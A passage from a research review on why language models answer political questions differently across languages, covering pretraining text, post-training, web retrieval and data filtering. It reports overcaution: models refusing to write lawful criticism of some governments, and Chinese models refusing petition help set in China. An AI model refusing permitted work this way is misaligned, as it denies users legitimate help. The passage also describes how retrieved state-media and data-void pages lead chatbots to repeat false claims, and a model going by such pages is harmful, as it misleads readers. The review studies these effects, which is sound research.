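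The causal evidence is much weaker for moral judgements than for state media, because nobody seems to have run a training experiment like that of Waight and colleagues with text from different national webs. Researchers could take three copies of one model and continue pretraining each on the same amount of text from a different source, using Arabic Wikipedia, local Arabic news and English news translated into Arabic. They could then ask each copy the same moral questions. If the copies gave the same answers, the Western content that Naous and colleagues found would affect a model's choice of names and dishes but probably not its moral judgements.

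## Are the differences caused by pretraining text or by something else?

Pretraining text is probably one cause of the political differences between answers in different languages, but there are other possible causes. A model may understand one language poorly, its developer may have changed its answers after pretraining, or a chatbot may be repeating a page it has just found on the web. Even where pretraining text is the cause, the government may not have shaped that text, because citizens can write favourably about their country without direction from the state. Several of these causes can operate at once, but we would expect different results from each.

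### Ordinary opinion

People who write in Vietnamese may think better of Vietnam's government than people who write in English do. A model trained on their text would then give more favourable answers in Vietnamese even if state media did not exist.

In the cross-country comparison by Waight and colleagues, models answered more favourably about a country in its own language mainly where the press is less free. National pride alone doesn't explain this, since it should produce more favourable answers for almost every country. A narrower version of the explanation is still possible, because people under a controlled press may praise their government out of approval, belief in what state media tell them, or fear of criticising it. Any of these motives would produce the same trend across countries, and only approval could be free of state influence.

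The training experiment better separates the effect of public opinion from that of state direction. Ordinary citizens' views can't easily explain why scripted articles had a larger effect than matched articles from the same newspapers. Those views could account for part of the effect of random Chinese web pages, so the experiment supports both explanations, each for a different part of the shift. However, even the random pages contain only what remains after censorship and self-censorship, so they are a poor measure of what Chinese people think.

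Chupilkin found that models' answers about the war in Ukraine correlate with public views of Russia. The answers could reflect either public opinion or Russian messages, because those messages may both persuade the public and enter the training text. It would help to compare countries where the public holds similar views of Russia but the government controls the press to different degrees, although the survey covered only 35 countries, which leaves few good pairs. A change of government offers another test, because state outlets can reverse their line within weeks, while public opinion usually moves more slowly. Testing a model trained on text from the months after the change would show whether its answers match the state outlets or public opinion.

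### Weak language ability

Sango had the weakest lean towards Ukraine in Chupilkin's study. This may be because poor understanding of a language pulls a model's scores towards the middle of the scale. The two ends of the country ranking are consistent with this explanation. After Ukraine, the countries with the most pro-Ukrainian scores were Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland, whose national languages each have at least eight million pages in FineWeb-2, according to Li and colleagues' page counts. The languages of Laos and the Maldives, near the other end of the ranking, have only about 350,000 pages each. But the Baltic states and Poland also have obvious political reasons to side with Ukraine, so we can't tell from the ranking alone which explanation is right.

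A set of control statements could. Researchers would add pairs of true and false statements about uncontroversial facts, written in the same style as the political ones, and measure how far apart the model scores them in each language. Suppose the average gap between true and false statements is 90 points in Ukrainian but only 40 in Sango. If political statements lose as much of their contrast as factual ones, one can correct the Sango balance:

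corrected balance = −27.31 × 90 / 40 ≈ −61

On these invented figures, Sango would move from the weakest lean towards Ukraine to one of the strongest. If the gap in Sango were also 90 points, no correction would be needed, and weak understanding would be a poor explanation for the weak lean. The test would have to use facts the model knows in English, so that a low score reflects trouble with the language rather than ignorance of the subject.

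Researchers could run a second test by adding subjects on which models side with Russia in well-resourced languages. If the Sango answers on those subjects moved away from Russia, weak understanding would be the better explanation, because it should pull every score towards the middle, whichever side the model normally takes. Pro-Russian training text should pull scores towards Russia on those subjects too.

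Weak ability in a language is much less likely to explain the gap between Chinese and English, because models have plenty of text to learn from in both. The placebo checks in the cross-country comparison are also evidence against this explanation.

### What developers add after pretraining

Post-training and content filters should affect a model's answers differently from pretraining text. A slant caused by a developer's choices should appear in that developer's models across languages. It may also involve treating similar topics very differently, such as refusing to discuss one leader while readily discussing another. Web text contains few refusals of that kind for a model to imitate.

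For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board put seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places to ten models, one of them Meta's. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is paid for by a trust that Meta funds. It ran the test in March 2026. Two of the seven kinds of request asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising those in power, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

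All the requests were in English and came from an address in Australia, where the criticism is legal. On average, the models refused 14% of the requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The table shows results for seven of the models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
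| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Small differences between models mean little here, because some of the Board's figures conflict. For example, according to the text, Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests for critical material, but a table lists a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan. The large differences are more informative. American developers presumably train on much the same public web text, so pretraining text alone is unlikely to explain why Claude Sonnet 4 refused most requests about the restrictive places and Grok 4 Fast refused none.

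The refusals also varied from one leader to another. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, and did the same for Saudi Arabia's crown prince and the king of Thailand. Its refusals sometimes included a statement that it did not write such material about any political leader, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused every flyer about the king of Cambodia but wrote every one about Turkey's president, even though Turkey is also on the restrictive list.

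The refusal could arise without any developer writing a rule about Cambodia. A model could learn from web text that insulting the king is a crime there, and learn in post-training to avoid requests that might get someone into trouble. It would need both lessons to produce the refusal. For almost all the requests about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal penalties or laws against insulting royalty. But the Board rightly warns that a model's stated reasons don't reliably show what caused its answer.

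Caution about local law can't explain the results for Taiwan, which protects free speech. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan itself as a sensitive subject, either from text about the dispute with China or from its post-training.

The Board also asked the models for opinions, such as whether there were good reasons to join a protest. The models refused 41% of the time for both groups of places, but when they answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places. Of the 232 answers advising against protest in restrictive places, 133 mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 in permissive places. The Board counted all the answers advising against protest as favourable to the government. A model's favourability score can therefore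 rise because it warns people that the police are dangerous, even though the warning doesn't praise the government.

Because every request was in English, the study can't explain differences between languages. It shows that a model may treat governments differently even when the language stays the same. The Board doesn't settle on a cause, but it suggests that weak associations may come from training data and that more consistent behaviour more likely comes from later stages.

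#### Chinese developers

Chinese developers have a legal reason to restrict political answers. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, AI services in China must register with the country's internet regulator before public launch, and 611 had done so by November 2025. CEIAS also reports that in Pan and Xu's study, models from Chinese companies refused between 30% and 60% of 145 sensitive political questions, while Western models refused at most 3%. A gap this large is hard to attribute to Chinese web text, because Western companies also use it.

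Refusals also explain much of the difference in how often Chinese and Western chatbots debunk pro-China falsehoods. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk such falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond, so their failure rate doesn't mean they endorsed the claims half the time.

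A refusal rate doesn't show what in a request leads a model to refuse. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing requests that are identical except for their place names. A user might ask for help with a lawful petition in Beijing and Shanghai, in two foreign cities, or in two invented ones. The requests either express a political opinion or involve organising other people, and either support or oppose the government. The table shows how often the models explicitly refused in English.

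| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan when asked to help with a petition in a Canadian city. When the same request used Chinese city names, it refused and pointed the user towards official channels. Tests with invented cities rule out a general reaction to place names. The American models also refused more often when the setting was China, so part of the effect is not specific to Chinese developers.

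The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved mobilising people than on whether it opposed a government. They refused 23.6% of requests to express support for a government and 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of one. The rates were 41.7% for expressing opposition and 65.7% for mobilising people against a government. A model that had only learned praise for the Communist Party from its training text should help with a rally for the party. Liu and colleagues connect the pattern to earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors concentrated on posts that could bring people together and left much criticism of the government online.

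This makes deliberate restriction more likely but doesn't prove it. Liu and colleagues could observe only the answers, not how the developers produced them, and they name uncertainty about regulations, safety training on related subjects and the mix of training text as possible causes. They also counted requests blocked by a provider's content filter as refusals, so some refusals didn't come from the model itself. The comparison between countries of origin is also weaker evidence than the one within models. Chinese models refused political requests more often than American ones, even after adjusting for how often each group refused other harmful requests, but randomly assigning the country labels would produce a difference at least as large about a quarter of the time.

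When the team repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models were about 42 percentage points less sensitive to whether the request was set in China. They also avoided the task without openly refusing in 23% of answers, compared with 2% in English. Comparing refusals alone would therefore overstate how freely the models answered in Chinese, but counting evasions as refusals did not remove the difference between the languages.

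#### DeepSeek in two languages

A developer can also affect what a model says when it does answer. For the companion website to the *Nature* study, Messing compared nine current models' answers about China within a single language. A model judge chose the more favourable of two answers, and a statistical method then turned these contests into a ranking. The method, called a Bradley-Terry model, gives each model a strength, so that

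probability that A beats B = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models. If they are 3 and 1, A should win 75% of the contests.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ranked first in both Chinese and English. Messing's spot checks found party phrases in its English answers, including "whole-process people's democracy". If the model were favourable only because it drew on Chinese text when answering in Chinese, its English answers should have been more like those of its rivals. The result suggests that the developer's choices matter, and these include the pretraining mixture as well as post-training. Training on more Chinese text than rivals use could also make a model more favourable in every language.

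The Oversight Board's results for older DeepSeek models rule out one explanation, a filter in DeepSeek's own app. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's yes-or-no opinions about Chinese leaders and institutions were favourable, as were 84% of DeepSeek-R1's 56. The Board ran both models on Google's cloud service with the additional content filters switched off, so the slant must be in the models themselves.

DeepSeek is an extreme case of a wider pattern. Liu and colleagues cite Buyl and others (2026) as evidence that models from different geopolitical settings take different ideological positions, which is consistent with developers influencing their models. But language matters too, since every current model in Messing's tests, whatever its origin, favoured China more in Chinese than in English.

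That shared gap is hard to explain as deliberate policy, since OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to train their models to praise the Chinese government, least of all only in Chinese. But they could still widen the gap by accident. If most post-training examples are in English and teach a model to give balanced answers about governments, that training may carry over only partly to Chinese. The Chinese answers would then keep more of the slant from the pretraining text.

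Researchers could test whether pretraining causes the differences by comparing base models with their post-trained versions in several languages. Base models don't answer questions reliably, so researchers would have to measure the probability a model assigns to different endings of a sentence, such as "fair" or "rigged" after a phrase about local elections. If the base model already showed the gap between Chinese and English, pretraining would be the likely source, but if the gap appeared only after post-training, then post-training would be.

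The existing evidence comes from smaller open models and is mixed. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 already had its political leanings before post-training, but the statements they tested were not about foreign governments. In the Chinese training experiment, post-training in Chinese shrank the effect of the added news. Waight and colleagues note that companies could remove the difference between languages, for example by translating questions internally or by extensive further training, but that state media could still influence the answers in every language. Matching answers in Chinese and English therefore do not prove that the training text had no effect.

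### Pages found by live search

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The system turns the user's question into one or more searches, selects some of the resulting pages, and adds passages from them to the model's prompt. The model then answers using both these passages and what it learned in training. This process does not change the model's parameters, so the answer can change as soon as the search results do.

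Retrieval can produce differences between languages even in a model with no slant, because a question in Russian tends to bring up Russian pages. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) measured this in AI systems' citations of news outlets. When users asked in their country's own language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English, and questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many citations to Chinese state media as questions in English.

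Popularity doesn't explain the high figures for national languages. The systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of news traffic. Paywalls and blocked crawlers may be part of the reason, as they are for training text.

The source may come from outside the country in question. When NewsGuard asked in Mandarin about the petition to impeach Taiwan's president, DeepSeek cited the Chinese-language site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, for the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed it. Microsoft's Copilot cited an English-language site from a network of fake news sites reportedly under the Chinese government's control.

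The simplest way to separate the effects of retrieval and training is to ask the same question with search switched on and off. Live search can't explain the earliest results, because GPT-3.5 answered without searching the web and still favoured China more in Chinese. The training experiment with Llama 2 also involved no search. But retrieval is the first cause to suspect when a current chatbot answers a question about last week's news.

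#### Feeding state media to a model

Li and colleagues tested how a model answers when the retrieved pages come from state media. They used 720 questions from BorderLines, the test that asks which country a disputed territory belongs to. Software converted each question and every article in their state media collection into lists of numbers, then selected the articles whose numbers were closest to the question's. The model then answered the question with those articles in its prompt.

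In one version, the models received only articles from the country associated with the question's language, so a question in Russian about Crimea retrieved only articles from Russian outlets. In the other, they received articles from all the countries that claim the territory. The team ran both versions with articles each country publishes in English for foreign readers and with articles it publishes for readers at home. For comparison, the models also answered with no retrieved text and with Wikipedia articles.

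The models' answers differed more between languages when they were given articles from only one country's outlets, and English-language articles had the largest effect. With those articles, two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, had bias scores above 100 on the BorderLines scale, meaning that answers in the controlling country's language named that country more than twice as often as answers in the other claimants' languages did. Li and colleagues suggest that state media for foreign readers may be more one-sided, and that models may adopt a biased view more readily from English text. They did not measure the two effects separately.

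Showing the models articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages and less biased for every model. But these answers agreed least with Wikipedia on who controls the territory. Overall, state media reduced that agreement in 8 of 16 comparisons, left it unchanged in 6 and raised it in 2, while Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8. Li and colleagues call this measure factuality, but it favors Wikipedia articles because the test takes its correct answers from Wikipedia.

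The experiment is strong evidence that retrieved text can change an answer, because only the text differed, but it is weaker evidence about today's chatbots. The other two models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All four, chosen to match an earlier study, are now old, and newer models may be better at noticing that a source has an interest in the dispute. A real search engine would also rarely return only articles from a single government's outlets, except on subjects or in languages with few other sources.

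#### Why two tests of propaganda disagree

In one recent test, chatbots mostly repeated Russian claims, while in another they mostly rebutted false claims from Russia, China and Iran. Subjects with little independent coverage explain much of this apparent contradiction.

For the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers looked for "data voids", subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote but mainstream outlets hardly cover. They wrote questions about these subjects and put them to Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both of which searched the web. Claude repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%.

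One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. It had not, but Russian state media reported that it had, and mainstream outlets had no reason to cover an event that never happened. In one answer, Mistral answered yes without qualification. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. GDI counted both answers as repeating the claim.

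The 70% figure therefore mixes answers that mislead the reader with answers that give a fair warning. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. Multiplying these shares by the overall rates gives about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's. The 128 answers also cover fewer than 128 questions. The researchers asked Mistral the Volnoye question eight times and got four different kinds of answer. If they repeated every question eight times, there were only 16 questions.

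NPR, the American public radio network, ran the second test with NewsGuard and reported it in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The test used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russian forces had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results did.

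A softer scoring rule doesn't explain the better result. To count as a debunk, an answer had to open with a direct and accurate reply or challenge to the question's premise, analyse the claim or its source correctly, and reach the right conclusion. Claude's answer about Volnoye would have failed, because it opened with the Russian claim.

The choice of questions is a better explanation. All 15 stories in the NPR test had spread on both websites and social media, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked each one. Events such as the shelling of a famous monastery also attract reporters. GDI chose its subjects because they lacked such coverage. A chatbot that relies on search can check the NPR stories against existing coverage, but it has very little to check claims about GDI's subjects against. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, also found in his own tests that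 AI tools gave inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

The two tests also covered different chatbots, which may explain some of the gap, though both included Claude. In the NPR test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. This is consistent with retrieved pages influencing the answers, but there may also be more state-aligned pages to find on the harder questions.

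Blocking bad sources may not be enough to stop a model from agreeing with false claims. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Without the list, 30 of 34 matched answers had listed sites in their search results, and with it, only one did. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was similar, 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, though the sample is too small to detect a modest effect. The claims may have reached Claude through other sites that repeated them, much as official Chinese wording spreads far beyond state media's pages.

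Neither test compared languages. NPR's questions were all in English, the language with the most independent news and fact-checks. Searches about a false story may find plenty of reliable coverage in English but little in Tajik, so the same chatbot could rebut the story in English and repeat it in Tajik without any difference in what it learned during pretraining.

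## What do standard data filters do to languages other than English?

Before training, developers filter web text to remove spam, pornography, abuse, poor writing and pages in the wrong language. The standard filters don't screen for ideology, but political views vary with the kind of website, so a rule about punctuation or swearing can still change how often each view appears in a corpus. Researchers have measured what some filters remove and how they affect models' test scores. For languages other than English, nobody seems to have measured how filters change the balance of viewpoints, so claims about this effect are inferred from how the filters work.

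### Sorting pages by language

Most language classifiers compare the short letter sequences in a page with those typical of each language. When they confuse the languages of two countries, web pages from one country end up in the other's corpus.

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) showed how common such errors were in *Quality at a Glance*. Their 51 volunteers checked up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language parts of five public collections. In 15 parts, the sample contained no correct sentences, and in 87, fewer than half the sentences were usable. Most of those 87 parts came from collections of translated sentence pairs, and 20 came from the 99 parts of mC4 and OSCAR, the two collections of ordinary web text.

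| Sentences in the audit | mC4 | OSCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every language counting equally | 72.4% | 87.2% |
| Wrong language | 16.0% | 6.3% |
| Not language at all | 11.4% | 6.5% |
| Correct, with larger languages counting more | 92.7% | 98.7% |

The last row helps explain why few people had noticed the problem, since large languages dominate any overall figure. The percentages are rough, because the audit concentrated on small languages and usually only one person judged each sentence. Some errors confused languages from different countries. For example, much of the mC4 text labeled Shona, a language of Zimbabwe and Mozambique, was really Kinyarwanda, which people speak mostly in Rwanda and Uganda.

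Stricter sorting leaves less text. When Kreutzer and colleagues applied a better classifier to one noisy collection, the share of its Lingala text that was correct rose from 8% to 80%, but the text shrank from about 22,000 sentences to 3,000.

FineWeb-2's classifier covers far more languages. To decide how high each language's minimum confidence score should be, Penedo and colleagues trained small models on nine test languages with different cutoffs. Arabic and Russian did best with cutoffs above 0.8, which removed about 5% of the documents, while Swahili did best at around 0.3, which removed 64%. They then adopted a formula for all languages that gives a cutoff in the best range for seven of the nine, but not for Chinese or Hindi.

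Small languages have a further problem, which follows from simple arithmetic. If *x* is a language's true share of the web, *r* the share of its pages that the classifier recognises, and *f* the share of other pages that it wrongly gives the same label, then

correct share of the labelled pages = *xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

Suppose one page in 100,000 is in a particular language, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of those pages but also gives that label to one in 10,000 of the other pages. Even with a classifier this accurate, only about 8% of the pages labelled as that language would be in it.

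Penedo and colleagues therefore compiled lists of words that occur almost only in one language. For the worst-affected languages, they dropped documents that contained none of the words on that language's list. In the three languages that native speakers checked, the share of correctly labelled documents rose from 69% to 95% for Bavarian and from 2% to 27% for Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, but only from 1.8% to 4.1% for Moroccan Arabic. Most pages labelled Gilaki are still in another language, probably Persian.

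Some word lists were too strict, so the team restored pages whose web addresses contained a term linked to the language. For Nigerian Pidgin, the terms include "pidgin" and ".ng", and one of the restored pages comes from the BBC's Pidgin service. This exception is sensible, but it favours outlets that put the language or country in their addresses over people who write Pidgin on a general forum.

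Related languages are still mislabelled in newer corpora. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) presents a European corpus of nearly 200 languages, and fluent readers checked samples in 23 of them. Errors were rare in most, but between 66% and 75% of the documents labelled Bosnian were in another language, mainly Serbian. Li and colleagues report that state media supply 7.0% of the Latin-script Serbian pages in FineWeb-2, and that 95.5% of those come from controlled outlets. If the same shares hold for the mislabelled pages, and these make up 70% of the Bosnian text, almost 5% of that text would be Serbian from controlled outlets. This is only a rough estimate, because the two corpora differ.

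### Rules on length, punctuation and repetition

After sorting documents by language, FineWeb-2 filters them with rules based on counts. It drops documents that have fewer than 50 words, fewer than two of the language's most common words, or more than a tenth of their characters in repeated lines. Other limits, such as those on average word length and the share of lines that end without punctuation, vary by language.

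To set these limits, Penedo and colleagues compared several methods by training 207 small models. For the rules on punctuation and line breaks, the best method was to set each limit so that the most extreme 10% of a language's Wikipedia would fail. These rules removed 40% of web text on average. In separate tests, the rules on word length and similar features removed 47%, and the rules on repetition removed 26%.

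Wikipedia thus became the standard for a normal page. Like an encyclopedia entry, a news article has full paragraphs that end in full stops. A forum thread has many short lines, including usernames and dates, and its writers often leave out the final full stop. The same limits therefore probably remove more argument between citizens than news, official or independent. mC4 used a blunter rule that required at least three lines of 200 or more characters, so a thread of one-sentence replies would fail however many replies it had.

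Using Wikipedia as the standard can also go wrong in small languages. After language sorting, Penedo and colleagues had two terabytes of text labeled as Dagbani, which has about a million native speakers and little presence online. Most of it was actually English and German. The common-word rule failed to remove this text because Dagbani Wikipedia contained untranslated English articles, which put English words on the list of common Dagbani words. Once the team cleaned the Wikipedia text, the rule removed more than 99% of the documents.

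Filters also treat copies differently depending on the language. In HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues remove near-copies across all crawls for most languages. For English, Russian and Chinese, they remove them only within each crawl, to save computation. An official article in Chinese that stays online for years can therefore enter the corpus many times, while one in Hungarian should enter once.

### Blocked words and sites

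The simplest word filter drops a page if it contains any word on a list. Google used one for C4, its English corpus. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes "sex". *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) cites evidence that blocking pornographic content also removes some text about LGBTQ people and some text in African American English. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes C4's list as removing a disproportionate amount of African American dialect.

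Word lists have similar problems in Dutch. The filter for *Fietje* (2024), a Dutch model, dropped every document that contained a listed word. The list includes "idioot" (idiot), "verdomme" (damn) and "zak", which can be an insult but usually means a bag or pocket. The filter could therefore remove an article about plastic bags, or one condemning "kopvod", a slur for a Muslim headscarf that is also on the list. In the documentation, the developer acknowledges the ambiguous words and says a later version will refine the list.

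A filter that removes every document containing a listed word is more likely to remove long conversations than short ones. Suppose 2% of forum posts contain a listed word, posts are independent, and each thread counts as one document. A thread of *n* posts then passes the filter with probability 0.98ⁿ. Threads on the Swedish forum Flashback average 14 posts in computing and 62 in politics. At those lengths, about 75% of computing threads would pass but only 29% of politics threads, even if people swore equally often in both.

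Word lists also miss hateful text that avoids the listed words. mC4's builders removed pages with "bad words", but the Dutch investigation found the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront among the corpus's 200 largest Dutch sites. There seems to be no systematic count of the slurs these lists miss in smaller languages.

Blocking a whole site has a much larger effect than dropping single pages. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a filter that starts with a public list of adult and other unwanted sites, adds any site where the share of pages with banned expressions exceeds a low limit, and blocks 5ch.net, a large anonymous forum, by name. The developers write that they accepted the loss of many harmless sites to make the model less harmful. The filter removes 5ch's discussions of elections along with its abuse. For Swedish, the developers of GPT-SW3 deliberately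 included two large forums, so how much ordinary argument a model is trained on can depend on a choice that developers make differently in each country.

### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier scores the whole text, so in principle it can distinguish an insult from a report about one. *Apertus* documents such a filter for nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. The builders trained one classifier per language on examples labelled for violence and for bias about race, gender, religion and disability. They counted an example as toxic if it scored above zero in any of these categories. They then removed the 5% of documents in each language that the classifier scored as most toxic.

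Removing the same share of pages in every language ignores differences in how common abusive pages are. Suppose a filter removes 5% of pages in each language. If 1% of a language's pages are abusive, even a perfect classifier would remove four harmless pages for every abusive one. If 10% are abusive, it would leave half of them in the data. A real classifier may also give high scores to accounts of ethnic violence or religious persecution, which tend to use the same words as abuse. *Apertus* reports how the scores are distributed, but not what kinds of pages the filter removed.

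A single cutoff for all languages would cause a different problem, because equally toxic texts may score differently in different languages. *Toxic Bias* (2023) tested Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service, and found that it gave German tweets higher scores than English ones. German Wikipedia summaries also scored higher than English ones, which suggests that the gap is not simply due to ruder tweets in German. With the same cutoff, a moderator would remove more tweets and more users in German than in English. The German scores also formed abnormal clusters that did not appear in Arabic, Chinese or Japanese, so the error seems to be specific to German.

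Many languages have no toxicity filter. *Apertus* filters for toxicity in nine languages, which do not include Arabic, Russian or Turkish, and does no quality or toxicity filtering outside the 20 languages with the most text. A bad classifier is therefore less likely to remove harmless text in small languages, but models that learn those languages are also trained on more of the abusive text.

### Choosing text that resembles a reference

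The newest filters rank documents by quality and keep only the best. A classifier learns from examples that developers consider good and a second set, usually ordinary web pages. It then scores every document by how closely it resembles the good examples.

The pages a filter keeps depend largely on which texts are chosen as good examples. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) describes using questions from knowledge tests for FineWeb-2-HQ, the filtered corpus that the Apertus builders used. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) adds encyclopedia-style text and about 75,000 conversations between people and GPT-4 in 74 languages. A page in any of those languages can then score well partly because it resembles an American chatbot's answers.

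The standard may even come entirely from English. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that a classifier trained only on English examples of educational text improved test scores when used to select pages in other languages. This is useful where good examples are scarce, but it means judging Turkish writing by a standard learned from English pages. People also disagree about quality within one language. When two readers checked Czech text for Oepen and colleagues, one marked 34% of it as unnatural and the other 1%.

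An example with invented numbers shows how such a filter could raise the state's share of political text. Suppose a language has 1,000 political pages, and a quality classifier keeps half the news but only one in twenty forum threads.

| Political pages | Before filtering | After filtering | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official news | 100 | 50 | 10% | 22% |
| Independent news | 300 | 150 | 30% | 65% |
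| Forum threads | 600 | 30 | 60% | 13% |

The share of official news more than doubles because the filter removes forum arguments. The filter treats official and independent news alike, so the share of independent news grows by the same proportion.

Publishers' opt-outs could add to the effect. *Apertus* reports that applying websites' January 2025 crawling rules to all text collected since 2013 removed about 4% of the tokens in languages other than English. If half the independent news in the example disappeared this way and official outlets still allowed crawling, the official share would reach 32%. This is plausible because Li and colleagues found a recent fall in independent outlets' pages in English crawls.

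The closest measurements are of English text. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) found that news and explanatory articles contain the highest proportion of text rated high quality. *AboutMe* (2024) found that three of the filters it tested, including one trained to prefer the kind of page that Wikipedia cites, favoured news and media sites, while one based on Wikipedia's own text slightly disfavoured them. Official news would therefore not benefit from every quality filter. A classifier trained on exam questions might give a low score to a report full of party slogans.

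Li and colleagues counted state media in FineWeb-2, whose builders used no quality classifier of this kind. Researchers could use the same list of websites to check whether the state's share is higher in FineWeb-2-HQ, which is also public. The result would matter most for the last fifth of Apertus's pretraining, when its builders tightened the filter from the best 33% of documents to the best 10%.

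### Effects on the models

Filtering does improve models on ordinary tests. Penedo and colleagues measured this by training a separate 1.46-billion-parameter model on the text from each successive stage of their pipeline in each language. The table shows average scores for five languages, where 0 means random guessing and 100 is perfect. Each column adds one pipeline step to the previous column.

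| Language | Language sorting | Deduplication | Counting rules | Repeating some documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21.7 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| French | 18.3 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 |
| Russian | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Turkish | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 |

The counting rules helped in all five languages, but deduplication alone slightly lowered scores in French and Thai. FineWeb-2 produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages, though some corpora that specialists built for a single language did even better.

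More filtering does not always produce a better model. Oepen and colleagues trained three Spanish models: one on the documents with the highest quality scores, one on those with the lowest, and one on a random sample. The lowest-scoring text clearly produced a worse model, but the highest-scoring text was not clearly better than the random sample. They suggest that the highest-scoring text may have been too uniform. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), filtering made little difference to models trained on most language editions of Wikipedia. It helped in Cebuano, whose edition had many articles written by bots, but hurt in Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, where it removed too much of a small corpus.

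The 84 tests Penedo and colleagues used can't show whether a filter changes a model's politics. The tests cover reading, knowledge and reasoning, and the team chose them partly because scores on them rise steadily during training. A question with no right answer, such as whether a government deserves support, could not meet that requirement. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't measure bias or diversity. But they released the documents as they were before applying the counting rules, so researchers could train one Hungarian model on that version and another on the final corpus, then compare what the two write about Hungary's government.

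## Can ideological content be filtered out, and at what cost?

Developers can remove some ideological content from a national web corpus. But blocking official sites leaves most copies of official text in place, and broader filters also remove facts, quotations and criticism. These losses are easier to estimate than the benefits, because no developer seems to have published political tests of the same model trained with and without such a filter.

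### Blocking whole sites

The simplest method is a blocklist of controlled outlets. We can use Li and colleagues' page counts to estimate how much of FineWeb-2 it would remove. For each language, we multiply state media's share of pages by the fraction of those state media pages that come from controlled outlets. For Uyghur, this is 17.8% × 58.5%, or about 10.4% of Uyghur pages.

| Language | Share of pages lost | Pages lost |
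|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 10.4% | 17,000 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 6.7% | 39,000 |
| Khmer | 5.8% | 92,000 |
| Turkmen | 5.2% | 12,000 |
| Belarusian | 4.7% | 98,000 |
| Maltese | 4.5% | 22,000 |
| Arabic | 4.4% | 2.7 million |
| Hungarian | 3.1% | 1.5 million |
| Vietnamese | 2.0% | 1.2 million |
| Russian | 0.9% | 6.6 million |
| Chinese | 0.15% | 1 million |

The share of news lost would be larger than these percentages. If a fifth of Belarusian pages were news and the controlled outlets published only news, the blocklist would remove almost a quarter of news pages (4.7 of every 20). It would remove reports on floods, football and new laws along with the praise for the president.

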